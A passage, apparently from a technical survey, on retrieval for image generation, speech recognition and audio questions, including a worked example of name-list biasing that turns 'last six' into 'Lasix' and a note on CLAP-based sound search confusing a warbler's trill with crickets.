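Search clearly helps, but an agent built on a leading model found a correct reference only about half the time. A search for a team's new kit, for example, also returns last season's. Li and colleagues kept only subjects for which at least half of the image results showed the wrong thing, so references for other rare subjects should be easier to find. Their own model, Ranger-8B, first looks for a written description, then checks candidate pictures against it and against each other, and then crops out the subject. It has an advantage over the others because it was trained on prompts made in the same way as the test prompts, but from earlier news.

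References are cropped because generators tend to reproduce everything in them. Given a photograph of a bottle among cans, a generator may draw the cans too. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) lists related faults, in which the generator distorts the layout, blends two identities or copies the reference's style. A generated picture can also be too close to somebody's photograph, and a score for resemblance to the real subject would not penalise that.

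### Names for a speech recogniser

For speech, the usual form of retrieval is a list of names or terms that the speaker is likely to use, taken from a contact list, say, or a patient's record. One common method adds a bonus to any transcript that contains a listed name:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,n(y)$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $y$ a possible transcript, $n(y)$ the number of listed names in it and $\lambda$ the size of the bonus.

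Lasix and Losec are two medicines with similar names. Suppose a recogniser gives "Losec" a probability of 60% and "Lasix" 40%, and the patient's record lists only Lasix. A bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of "Lasix" by $e$, or about 2.7, raising its probability to 64%. If the list is instead the hospital's whole catalogue of medicines, both names get the bonus and their probabilities stay the same.

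The bonus can also make the recogniser insert a name that nobody said. Suppose a doctor says "the last six weeks", and the recogniser gives "last six" 70% and "Lasix" 30%. The same bonus raises "Lasix" to 54%, so the recogniser chooses it. Longer lists make this error more likely. If each name had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly inserted in a given sentence, a list of 10 names would cause an error in one sentence in 10,000, while a list of 5,000 would cause one in about one sentence in 20.

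In tests on audiobooks, Le and colleagues (2021) used a method of this kind to cut the error rate on rare words by more than half, but the benefit shrank as they added irrelevant words to the list. Their lists always contained the rare words that the reader spoke, which a real contact list or patient record may not.

Whisper has no such bonus built in, but it accepts a prompt of up to 224 tokens, enough for a few dozen names, which its decoder treats as the transcript so far. Listing names in the prompt probably also makes them more likely to appear in the output during silence, when the decoder already tends to invent text.

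### Questions about recordings

There is much less evidence on retrieval for audio questions than for text, and less than for images. The tests of absent sounds described earlier measure what a model detects when it has no index to search, so they can't show what retrieval would change.

Retrieval methods for sound mostly copy those for images. CLAP, the counterpart of CLIP for sound, puts recordings and descriptions in one embedding space. RECAP, a captioning system from 2023, uses CLAP to find descriptions of similar recordings and gives them to the model that writes the caption. When someone asks a question aloud, a system can transcribe it and run an ordinary text search, but if it mishears a name, the search will fetch the wrong page.

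Similar sounds can also have different sources. The grasshopper warbler's song is a long trill that sounds like an insect. A search for similar recordings may well return recordings of crickets, and a model that relied on those results would wrongly tell a birdwatcher that the sound came from an insect rather than a bird.
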